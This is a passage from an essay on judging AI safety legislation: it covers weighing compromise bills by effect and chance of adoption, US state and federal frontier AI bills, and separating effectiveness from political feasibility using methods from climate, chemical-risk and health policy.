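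The modelers' main reply is that a scenario shows what would follow from its assumptions and is not a forecast or a recommendation. In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015), Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the IPCC's work on reducing emissions, and Martin Kowarsch argued that scientific advisers should act like mapmakers, setting out several routes with their costs and side effects and leaving the choice to policymakers. The 2014 report also stated that the methods for removing carbon were uncertain and risky, and that many models could not reach the strictest targets without them. Without carbon capture and storage, the average cost of meeting such a target rose by 138%.

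The modelers were open about that figure, but a reader could miss that it averages only the four models that could still meet the target. The others are left out because a model that finds no solution produces no cost estimate. A list of successful scenarios can make a target look easier to meet than it is, even if every scenario is reported honestly.

The reliance on negative emissions could also come from discounting, rather than political pressure alone. Models that minimize cost usually discount future spending. At 5% a year, spending $100 to remove a ton of carbon in 50 years counts as about $9 today, so the lowest-cost scenario often removes carbon later instead of cutting emissions now. Anderson's count shows how much the scenarios depended on assuming negative emissions, but not why the modelers assumed them.

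In *Feasibility of Peak Temperature Targets in Light of Institutional Constraints* (2024), Bertram and colleagues later tested such limits by comparing scenarios from several models with and without constraints on what the world could realistically do, including how well governments in different regions can carry out climate policy. In the most ambitious scenarios, the chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C fell from about 50% without the constraints to between 5% and 45% with them. Institutional constraints had the largest effect. Faster cuts in energy demand made it cheaper to stay below 2°C but did little to improve the odds for 1.6°C.

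With a range from 5% to 45%, the limits might matter a great deal or very little. But because the researchers published both sets of results, a reader who thinks governments are more capable than the limits imply can use the higher figure. The institutional limits also reflect governments' ability to act more than their willingness, so they don't measure the chance that a legislature adopts a climate law.

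### Checking estimates of AI policies

An analyst who suspects that politics has shaped a list of AI policies can start by checking what is missing from it. In mid-February 2020, anyone who compared SAGE's papers with what China was doing would have noticed measures that the papers left out. An analyst can similarly compare the AI list with laws in force anywhere and with serious proposals from both supporters and opponents of regulation. A missing policy may just be a bad one, so the analyst should ask who removed it and why. If someone removed it because they thought it would never pass, its effect may never have been estimated. Surveys can also exclude such policies, as when the Delphi study asked experts to imagine only "pragmatic mitigations".

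Assumptions about compliance need a named source. For an AI law, useful evidence would include how often similar companies have broken similar rules and what regulators did about it. The surprising obedience of the British public is weak evidence of how well an AI law would be followed, because it came from millions of people who could see the danger on the news, whereas an AI law would mostly bind a few companies that may profit from evading it.

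The analyst should also keep dated copies of each estimate, to check whether it changes when only the politics has changed. Suppose an expert says in March that a license for frontier developers would prevent 10% of serious incidents. In June, after an attack makes licenses popular in the legislature, she says 20%. She may have learned something about licenses from the attack, for example that the attackers used a model a licensing office would have rejected. She may also have learned that serious incidents are more common than she thought, but that would raise the total number prevented, not the share. If she can't point to anything she learned about licenses, their new popularity has probably influenced her estimate.

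A related check, suggested by climate targets, is to ask an expert in advance what would make a goal unattainable. This can help an analyst notice estimates that stay favorable when they should get worse. If the expert says that a safety standard must be in force by 2028 to prevent most incidents, and then in 2028 moves that deadline to 2031, the analyst should ask which assumption changed.

These checks are harder for AI policy than for climate policy because experts mostly estimate the effects of AI policies by judgment instead of modeling them. Anderson could count 344 scenarios because a database recorded their assumptions, but an expert who answers only "10 in 100" hasn't stated any assumptions. The closest equivalent to Bertram and colleagues' method is to ask each expert for two estimates, one assuming the regulator has all the staff and powers it needs and one assuming it has only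 what it is likely to get.

An expert's first answer may anchor the second. Asking separate groups would avoid this, but most panels are too small. If 24 experts are split into two groups of 12, and individual estimates have a standard deviation of 10 incidents, the difference between the group averages has a margin of error of about 8 incidents. It is usually better to ask every expert both questions and reverse the order for half of them.

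Mistakes about AI policies may also last longer than mistakes about Covid policies. In March 2020, infections doubled every three or four days, and hospital data showed the weakness of the milder plans within weeks. If analysts wrongly assume that a strict AI law would do little, and no legislature passes it, they will have no comparable data with which to correct the mistake.

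## Judging a weaker policy offered as a compromise

Legislatures rarely vote on the exact policy that an analyst ranked. Opponents offer to drop their objections if the sponsors weaken the bill, and supporters must then decide whether the weaker version is worth accepting. An analyst can help them by asking how much less effective it would be, how much more likely it is to be adopted, what else supporters would have to concede, and whether adopting it would make a stronger policy more or less likely later.

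### A test in four steps

Policy A, the audit law, would prevent 10 of every 100 serious incidents and has a 20% chance of adoption. Suppose its opponents offer a compromise in which developers would have to publish safety plans and follow them, but no outside auditor would check. The numbers that follow are invented.

1. **Effect given up.** The compromise would prevent 5 incidents, half as many as A. A's expected value is 2.0, so the compromise needs a chance of at least 2.0 ÷ 5 = 40% to match it.
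2. **Chance of adoption.** The compromise has a 50% chance, which gives it an expected value of 2.5 and puts it ahead of A.
3. **Other concessions.** The bill would also override a state law that prevents 1 incident. The net effect falls to 4 and the expected value to 2.0, so the two are tied.
4. **Later policy.** The bill's supporters hope to pass a license for frontier developers in a few years, which would prevent another 30 incidents and now has a 10% chance. If adopting the compromise raised that chance to 14%, the compromise would gain 0.5 × 0.04 × 30 = 0.6 and beat A by 2.6 to 2.0. If it lowered the chance to 6%, the compromise would lose 0.6 and fall behind, at 1.4.

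As a formula, the value of a compromise is

p × [E − G + (q₁ − q₀) × L],

where p is its chance of adoption, E is its effect, and G is the effect of whatever else the bargain gives away. L is the additional effect of the later policy, and q₁ and q₀ are the later policy's chances with and without the compromise. In the example, the first three steps produce a tie, so the sign of q₁ − q₀ decides the answer.

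That difference is also the hardest part to estimate, but an analyst who can't estimate it can still work out how large it would have to be to change the decision. If the compromise had an 80% chance of adoption, it would lead A by 3.2 to 2.0 after three steps and would lose that lead only if it cut the license's chance by more than five percentage points.

Adopting the full policy may also affect later policy, so the analyst should count that effect too. If passing A would raise the license's chance from 10% to 20%, A would gain 0.2 × 0.10 × 30 = 0.6, enough to tie with the compromise at its best. The analyst should also check that the rest of a weakened bill still works without the part the sponsors dropped, since the theory of the second best implies that it may not.

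When there is no stronger bill to lose, a compromise only has to be better than doing nothing. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk and wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe, argues that a group could support recent state laws without giving up much because they weren't competing with anything stronger. But campaigning for a weak law leaves a group less time to campaign for a strong one, which Dickens suspects would usually be the better use of its time.

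### California's two bills

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the most expensive AI models, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, another bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models that use more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train | Same computing threshold, with most duties only for developers that earn over $500 million a year |
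| Safety plan | Developers write, follow and publish one | Developers write, follow and publish one |
| Release | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but developers publish a report on each new model |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
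| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a court could have asked whether a developer took reasonable care to prevent a disaster. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a weak plan, follows it and reports its incidents has done most of what the law requires. Many large developers had already published such plans, so the law mainly adds a legal duty to follow them, incident reporting and protection for employees. The maximum penalty also fell by at least 90%, from at least $10 million (10% of the cost of a $100 million training run) to $1 million.

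SB 53's better chance of adoption more than made up for its weaker provisions, at least in the short run. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a similar bill had little chance of becoming law before he left office in January 2027, so without SB 53, California would probably have gone more than a year with no such law. SB 53 gave up little else. It stops cities and counties from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but few were likely to try.

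#### What moderation bought

The bill's strength wasn't the only thing that changed between SB 1047 and SB 53, although supporters of compromise can point out that the sponsor and governor were the same and that the milder bill became law. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 they recommended transparency rules much like those in SB 53. That July, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which left states free to act. Newsom also signed SB 53 even though it has the same computing threshold as SB 1047, which his veto message had criticized for covering only the largest models and said could give the public a false sense of security.

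Others think SB 1047 was already moderate. One advocate of a pause in AI development argued in 2026 that the bill asked for little more than reasonable care, safety plans, audits and whistleblower protection, and that companies fought it anyway. Wiener had also weakened the bill in August 2024 by dropping a plan for a new state agency, removing criminal penalties for false statements, and limiting when the attorney general could sue before any harm occurred. On this view, the concessions made the bill less effective and gained nothing in return, so advocates should work on changing public opinion until stronger policies become plausible.

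The August concessions did gain some support, as Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. But OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, and the concessions didn't persuade Newsom, who vetoed the bill. An analyst can guard against this outcome by asking which member of the coalition each concession is meant to win over, and whether that member has promised anything in return.

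Bills in other states suggest that making a bill as mild as California's SB 53 is neither always necessary nor always enough to pass it. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill in 2026 much like SB 53, with safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed". In Illinois, SB 315 passed almost unanimously even though it requires the audits that SB 53 leaves out.

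### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and replaced a threshold based on computing spending with one of $500 million in annual revenue.

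The amended law is close to SB 53 but somewhat stronger. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of the 15 days SB 53 allows, and the law creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the technology policy reporter Rebecca Kern said that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and that a federal bill modeled on them would therefore meet less resistance from industry.

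SB 53 had two effects on New York that are hard to separate. It gave Hochul a tested model that large developers could accept, which may have made her more willing to sign the RAISE Act. It also gave those who wanted a weaker act a reason to ask New York to match California. If Hochul would otherwise have vetoed the June version, SB 53 helped New York get a law at all. If she would have signed it with smaller changes, SB 53 may have led New York to drop its ban on dangerous releases. The later term in the formula can therefore be positive or negative for the same law, depending on what one governor would otherwise have done.

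### The Great American AI Act

The most ambitious recent compromise is the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on June 4, 2026. The draft would set national safety rules for frontier developers in exchange for preemption, which means overriding state laws.

According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would turn the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into national standards. Large developers would also have to hire government-licensed private verifiers to assess whether they were keeping catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year, up from $15 million. In return, for three years,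 states could not regulate how companies develop AI models. The draft would override California's requirement to publish summaries of training data and part of its law on labeling AI-generated content. States could still regulate the use of AI, and ordinary product liability and civil rights laws would remain in force.

#### What the draft would have given away

On frontier safety alone, the June draft was stronger than any of the three state laws. Illinois's auditors check whether a company follows its own plan, but the federal verifiers would judge whether the plan was good enough. Most of the bargain's downside was in the third step of the test.

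The lost authority was potentially valuable because states were moving quickly. Within ten months, California had passed transparency rules, New York had added an office and a shorter reporting deadline, and Illinois had added yearly audits. A three-year freeze could have prevented several more such improvements. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would also use the provision in court to attack other state laws. But an analyst can't assume that every lost state law would have been good or would have survived White House opposition, which Utah's did not.

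The fourth step depended on what would happen when the freeze ended. Trahan's office presented the three-year limit on preemption as a way to keep Congress engaged. But Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the transparency and audit requirements would also expire after three years. If only the preemption expired, companies that wanted one national rule would have to return to Congress and offer something for it. If the requirements expired too, their supporters would also have to bargain, and opponents of regulation could let the federal requirements lapse by doing nothing.

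#### Why safety groups refused, and what they got

Many safety groups and unions rejected the draft. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, who opposed any attempt to restrict what states can do. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption "a generational mistake". The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. It said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

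In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, criticizes the groups that refused outright. He describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads against Trahan that ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. He thinks the groups made two bets. They expected the offer to improve as the public grew more worried about AI, and they wanted to keep a broad alliance with unions and child safety campaigners, most of whom would never trade state laws for rules on catastrophic risk. Leicht finds both bets reasonable but damaging. He doubts the draft would have passed anyway, but he worries that politicians who saw what happened to Trahan will avoid proposing compromises on AI safety at all.

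The offer improved seven weeks later, when Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of the draft's frontier rules. In November, Trahan outlined further changes.

| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would override | Laws on developing AI models | New duties in three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and verification, and incident reporting | Only laws weaker than the federal rules |
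| Outside checks | Audits and licensed verifiers for large developers | Yearly audits for large developers, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest | Wider verification, including audits of AI systems that help build new ones |
| Emergency powers | None of the kind added in July | Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model | Officials may also order developers to fix inadequate safeguards |
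| Obernolte's support | Yes | Yes | Not given by December 1 |

The July bill would give the Commerce Secretary substantial emergency power. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could halt the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would last 45 days at first and 90 days once final, and the Secretary could renew it with a new finding. Defying an order could cost a developer up to $10 million a day.

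The same summary contains two less obvious concessions. The emergency power would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the government would give up any other route it might have. The bill also defines risk mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore defend a dangerous model by claiming very large benefits, and verifiers would need a way to test that claim.

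Most safety groups liked the July bill much better. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Leicht thought it worth fighting for, and the general counsel of Encode, another safety group, called it meaningfully better than the draft. Trahan's office chose these quotations, so they are a poor sample of opinion. Even the supporters asked for changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill would otherwise leave a gap, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the main rules and could miss the deadline. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation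 still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

The improvement partly vindicates the groups that refused the June draft, but the value of refusing also depends on how it affected the chance of passing a federal law. Suppose the draft would have prevented a net 4 incidents and the July bill 8. Refusing the draft was then worthwhile only if the chance of passage fell by less than half. Nobody has measured this effect. Some of the improvement might also have come from consultation, since the sponsors had released the draft to collect comments, or from the Hugging Face attack, which became public five days before they introduced the bill.

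#### The position in December 2026

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December, Saxena reported. After Democrats won both chambers, Trahan began rewriting the bill. According to Lau and colleagues, she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She had not released a full text by the end of November. If the bill has not become law when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

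Industry groups still want a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on the association's own assumptions, so it is better evidence of how much the industry wants preemption than of the likely savings.

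Trahan's November version would let stricter state laws stand, so companies would gain much less from it. That could lower the bill's chance of adoption, since it would still need some Republican senators and Trump's approval. How much less companies would gain depends on how strong the federal rules are. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate at which Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If it did, states would have less reason to go further, and companies would get something close to a single standard without preemption. At the same debate, Fiefia objected even to a temporary freeze, saying that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

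Democrats now have to choose between seeking Obernolte's support and pursuing a stronger bill. If a partisan bill would prevent twice as many incidents as a bipartisan one, it is the better choice only if it is more than half as likely to become law. That condition is hard to meet for any bill Trump opposes, since he is in office until January 2029.

### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

Supporters of a weak AI law often call it a stepping stone to a stronger one. They expect officials to learn which companies can train dangerous models, published tests and protected whistleblowers to reveal alarming behavior, and legislators to get used to regulating AI. Opponents expect crowding out, in which legislators feel they have dealt with the problem and lose interest. In the formula, a stepping-stone effect makes q₁ − q₀ positive and crowding out makes it negative.

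Dickens reviewed the research briefly and found it inconclusive. He could think of some weak regulations that were followed by strong ones and others that were not. Where strong rules did follow, rising public concern might have caused both the weak rules and the strong ones. The most rigorous relevant work he found was a review by Beaman and colleagues (1983) of experiments on the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In the best-known experiment, from 1966, homeowners who had agreed to display a small sign about safe driving were far more likely to accept a large billboard on their lawn later. When Beaman and colleagues combined the studies, the average effect was weak, and nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect.

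These experiments also differ greatly from legislation. A homeowner who accepts a small sign may come to see himself as the kind of person who supports road safety. A legislature has hundreds of members, many of whom may have left before the next bill comes up, and companies will have had time to organize against that bill.

In *Sequencing to ratchet up climate policy stringency*, Pahle and colleagues (2018) studied actual policy in Germany and California. They argue that an early policy leads to a stricter one when it removes a particular barrier to the stricter one. The barriers they consider are high costs, opposition from groups that would lose, weak institutions, and the fear that other countries will do nothing. German subsidies for renewable energy, for example, helped make solar power cheaper and created an industry with a stake in climate policy. Both places tightened their policies,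 so the cases show how sequencing can work but not how often it fails.

SB 53 may make information less scarce by requiring developers to report incidents, but it does little to create an industry that would benefit from stricter rules. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal office with technical staff and a market for licensed verifiers, both of which a later licensing system could use. By their account, the FRONTIER Act is more likely to be a stepping stone, provided its preemption doesn't stop states from building the same things first.

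The best experimental evidence for crowding out comes from Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. In six experiments, they asked people about a carbon tax, sometimes alongside a much milder measure that would enroll households in green energy plans unless they opted out. People supported the tax less when the milder measure was also available. They concluded that the milder measure gave people false hope of solving the problem without much cost. The effect also appeared in an experiment on people involved in policymaking.

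The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little the mild measure would achieve and played down the economic cost of the tax. Support for the mild measure didn't fall. Advocates of a weak AI law can apply this by saying that its effect would be small, instead of presenting it as a solution. The comparison with AI isn't exact, because a carbon tax raises voters' own bills, while an audit law mostly costs companies. Voters may therefore be less eager for a mild substitute, but legislators who want to avoid a fight with those companies may be more eager.

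American AI laws since 2025 look more like stepping stones to stronger ones. California's transparency law came first, New York and Illinois went further, and the federal drafts built on all three. But several serious incidents occurred and AI systems became much more capable over the same period, so concern about AI might have produced stronger laws anyway. Without better evidence about a particular compromise, an analyst should probably set q₁ − q₀ at zero, then test values a few percentage points above and below.

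### How long the compromise lasts

The effect of a compromise also depends on how long it stays in force. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) complain that analysts who consider politics usually ask only whether a policy can pass. They want analysts to also ask whether it will build a constituency that defends it or provoke opposition that undermines it. Their example is the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, which has done both. Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017, when millions of people relied on it for insurance, but later that year they abolished the unpopular penalty for going without insurance.

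A law can be weakened before anyone benefits from it, as happened in Colorado. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 but postponed its start date. In May 2026, before the law had taken effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, and that the Electronic Privacy Information Center said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. Anyone who had counted the 2024 law as a success would have overestimated its effect. Illinois's audit requirement could also be weakened before it takes effect, because companies don't have to hire auditors until 2028.

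A policy supported by only one party can also end sooner. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. One advocate argues that working through a Democratic president turned Republicans against AI rules and reduced risk only slightly. Others think the opposition was weak and that safety advocates could overcome it. A partisan FRONTIER Act would be harder to revoke than an executive order because repealing it would take another act of Congress. But a hostile administration could still neglect to enforce it.

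An expiry date can matter even more than the risk of repeal. Suppose the compromise in the first example would prevent 5 incidents, spread evenly over ten years, but its safety duties expire after three years. It would then prevent only 1.5 incidents, so even if it were certain to be adopted, its expected value would be lower than A's 2.0. A 60% chance of renewal for the other seven years would raise its expected effect, if adopted, to 1.5 + 0.6 × 3.5 = 3.6.

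Licensed verifiers would have a financial reason to lobby for renewal, so the federal proposals would have a group of supporters that a pure transparency law lacks. But developers would choose and pay the verifiers, who could keep their clients by making the checks easy. The July bill would therefore require a yearly report to Congress on whether the verifiers remain independent of the AI industry.

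## Reporting effect and feasibility so that readers can separate them

A legislator judging a compromise needs to know how much of the policy's effect she would give up and how much the chance of adoption would rise, and she can't learn either from a single score. *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits* (Belzer, 2012) similarly argues that officials can't make sure a regulation matches their intentions if they can't tell the science in an analysis from the value judgments. Analysts of toxic chemicals and health programs have worked on this problem for decades.

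### Risk assessment and risk management

By the early 1980s, American regulators were under attack for their decisions on chemicals such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Congress asked for a study of whether to take the scientific work away from the agencies that wrote the rules. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), defined risk assessment as using facts to work out how exposure to a hazard affects health. It defined risk management as choosing among policies in light of that assessment and of engineering, economic, social and political concerns. By these definitions, political feasibility is part of risk management.

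A full assessment has four steps. Scientists establish whether a chemical causes a particular illness, how the risk changes with the dose, and how much of the chemical people are exposed to. They then describe the overall risk and its uncertainty. Because data are usually incomplete, they need assumptions, for example about how to infer the danger of a low dose from the effects of a high one. The council wanted agencies to agree on such assumptions in advance in written guidelines and to depart from them only for scientific reasons. It also wanted written assessments that outside scientists could review. Similarly, an analyst comparing AI laws could set one default compliance rate for all of them before estimating the effect of any single law.

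The council advised against moving the scientists to a separate organization. It compared four agencies and found no clear advantage in any one structure. It thought that the main problem was a lack of data, which a reorganization wouldn't fix, and that assessors and decision-makers needed to talk to each other.

Health agencies may have separated the two activities more than the council intended. D. Warner North, who had served on the 1983 committee, said at a later workshop that one could argue they had gone too far, according to an account from the National Academies Press. Some assessments also became very slow. The one for trichloroethylene, a solvent linked to cancer, began in the 1980s and was still unfinished more than 20 years later. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, blames companies, which gain from delay and so have a reason to demand more data and detail. Keeping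 political arguments out of an assessment therefore doesn't stop people from using it for political ends.

The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the distinction but changed the order of work. Officials first list the options for reducing a hazard, including doing nothing. Assessors then plan and carry out the analysis needed to compare those options, and officials choose only after assessors have checked that the analysis is good enough to tell the options apart. The council rejected the idea that assessors should know nothing about the decision, but it insisted that officials' preferences must not influence the calculations. For AI, assessors would estimate how much an audit law, a license and a reporting rule would each reduce a danger, not only how large the danger is.

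A drawback of starting with the options is that politics can affect which ones reach the list. Robinson and Levy (2011), in *The \[R\]Evolving Relationship Between Risk Assessment and Risk Management*, warn from experience with regulatory impact analysis that legal and political constraints may narrow the range of options. Agencies around the world have adopted the four steps, but this is not evidence that the steps improved decisions.

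### GRADE's tables in health

Health panels use a more detailed procedure. GRADE, an international working group on medical evidence, designed tables that panels use to move from evidence to a recommendation. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. Policymakers and a technical team first agree on the question. The technical team then summarizes the evidence on each criterion, and a panel judges the criteria one by one before making a recommendation.

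The criteria include the size of the benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, cost, fairness, acceptability to the main interested groups, and feasibility. Each criterion has its own row in a table, with columns for the panel's judgment, the research evidence and other considerations. In *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, which uses the same kind of table, a panel can rate the benefits as trivial, small, moderate or large, or say that they vary or that it doesn't know. A panel can therefore record that a program has a large effect and that doctors would resist it, without changing either judgment to fit the other.

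The rows for effect and feasibility also draw on different evidence. According to *Qualitative Evidence Synthesis (QES) for Guidelines*, reviews of randomized trials are the best source on effects, while reviews of interviews and similar research are better suited to acceptability and feasibility. For AI policy, this suggests asking security specialists what effects a policy would have and asking people who know the legislature whether it would be adopted.

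*Evidence-to-Decision Frameworks* (Meneses-Echavez, Alonso-Coello and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how well such tables work. In 11 studies of users' experiences, users liked the clear structure and said the tables helped people from different professions discuss a decision, but some found them slow to complete, and some had trouble telling acceptability from feasibility. In a comparison of 66 guidelines from 17 countries, those whose panels had used such a table scored higher on two standard measures of guideline quality. The comparison doesn't prove that the tables caused the higher scores, because better-funded or more careful organizations may be more likely to use the tables. All the researchers who wrote the summary belong to GRADE.

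*Use of qualitative research in World Health Organisation guidelines* examined 18 guidelines, of which 13 used qualitative research to judge acceptability and 12 to judge feasibility. Panels often justified calling a program acceptable or feasible by citing findings about its perceived benefits and harms. So a panel that already likes a program may not judge its feasibility independently, even when feasibility has its own row.

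GRADE's rows also don't measure political feasibility as defined here. "Feasible to implement" is mostly about technical feasibility, and "acceptable to key stakeholders" describes the coalition without giving a probability of adoption. An AI ranking that copied the table would need another row giving the probability of adoption in a stated place and period.

### Australia's second filter

In the Assessing Cost-Effectiveness (ACE) programme, a series of Australian studies that began around 2000, researchers first use the same method to calculate what each measure would cost per year of healthy life gained. A committee of officials, experts and other interested parties then assesses the strength of the evidence, fairness, acceptability, feasibility, sustainability and side effects. The committee's doubts appear beside the cost-effectiveness figure and don't alter it.

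ACE researchers reported effect and feasibility separately when they assessed a ban on television advertising of unhealthy food to children. In 2009 they estimated that the ban would cost A$3.70 per year of healthy life gained, far below the A$50,000 they treated as good value. Under the second filter, they noted concerns about limited evidence and resistance from industry. Australia's broadcasting regulator declined to impose a ban that year, but the estimate remained available to anyone who wanted to reopen the question, and a new ACE study in 2018 again found such restrictions good value.

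ACE has two weaknesses that an AI ranking could share. The committee has no formula for weighing the second filter against cost, so two committees could reach different recommendations from the same results. ACE also selected measures to study partly for their relevance to current policy, so politics could exclude a measure before either stage. The advertising case shows that an estimate can survive political resistance, but it doesn't show that governments with such estimates make better choices.

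### What evidence clearinghouses leave out

Clearinghouses, which collect studies and rate social programs for policymakers, mostly avoid mixing effect with feasibility by leaving feasibility out. In *What makes research adoptable at scale?*, Spohn, Linos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 prominent clearinghouses for the People Lab and found 22 criteria, with each clearinghouse using between two and 17. Nearly all considered study design, but few considered whether a government could adopt the program. This omission matters because, in the People Lab's experiment with city and county employees, political context affected which programs they recommended.

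Spohn and her co-authors propose three steps and tried them on the same 15,995 documents that the People Lab had checked for political context. They first ask whether a study is credible, then whether at least two credible studies have tested a program and most of them found that it worked, and finally whether the research describes the conditions for adoption. Only 14% of the documents met their standard for credibility. After manual checks, 65 pairs of a program and an outcome counted as effective.

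The result depends heavily on requiring two studies. In the automated count, dropping that requirement raised the number of effective combinations from 115 to 1,421. An audit law for frontier developers would fail even the looser test, since no credible study has measured its effect on serious incidents. AI policy analysts who adopted this standard would have almost nothing to rank, so they are better off reporting how weak the evidence is.

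The third step produces an "adoptability score" between 0 and 1 that measures only how much information is available. A program whose reports describe fierce opposition gets the same credit as one whose reports describe wide support. The score averages nine items, including the place and year of the study. The effective programs scored 0.75 on average, but only 0.28 for information on political context and 0.16 for legal context. A program with no political or legal information could score 7 ÷ 9, or 0.78. The researchers acknowledge that users may want to weight the items differently. A ranking of AI policies should give the political information itself.

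### Two views of the adviser's role

These procedures leave open how far an adviser should go toward recommending a policy. Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, described four roles in *The Honest Broker* (2007). A pure scientist does research without considering its use, and a science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single policy. An honest broker widens or clarifies the range of options so that decision-makers can choose according to their own values.

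Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts present a political preference as if it followed from the science. An analyst comes close to this, even without meaning to, by ranking a licensing requirement lower because it is unlikely to pass and then publishing the list as "the most effective AI policies", because readers lose an option for a reason they can't see.

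One criticism of the honest broker is that nobody can describe every option, and choosing which ones are serious enough to include already involves values. Pielke answers that a committee whose members hold different views can do this better than one person. Another criticism is that a longer list of options can help people who want to delay a decision. An analyst can reduce that risk by including the downsides of waiting.

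Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch, who compared advisers to mapmakers in the dispute over climate scenarios, give experts a larger role. They reject the idea that politicians should choose the goal and experts should find the means, because learning about the means can change people's minds about the goal. A government might favor a strict climate target until it learns how much farmland the cheapest route would need for energy crops. They therefore want researchers and interested groups to explore several routes together, including their side effects, and to revisit both the goals and the routes as evidence comes in. In AI policy, a legislature might reconsider how much competition it would give up for safety if it learned that a licensing requirement would leave only three developers in business.

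Critics doubt that such maps can be neutral. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study climate advice, argue that scenarios relying on large-scale carbon removal helped make such removal seem a normal part of climate policy. Users can also interfere with a map. In 2014, governments removed figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary of the IPCC report that Edenhofer helped lead, though the figures stayed in the full report. Mapping many routes also takes a lot of time and expertise, which a small group ranking AI policies may lack.

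Both views support reporting effect and feasibility separately. Pielke's view is easier to apply in a short ranking, because the analyst can take the goal of reducing serious incidents as given. Edenhofer and Kowarsch's view is more useful when policies have large side effects that could change what the legislature wants.

### A template with three policies

The template below borrows the separate rows of GRADE, the order of work in ACE, and the early list of options in the 2009 revision. It covers three invented policies: Policy A, the audit law; Policy B, here a rule requiring developers to report incidents; and Policy C, a government program that tests models. Some entries are the same for all three:

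- **Harm and baseline:** serious AI incidents over the next ten years, compared with no new law. The estimates assume 90% compliance.
- **Judges of effect:** 12 security and auditing specialists, in November 2026, who assumed that each policy had been adopted. Two work for auditing firms, and without their answers A's estimate falls from 10 to 9.
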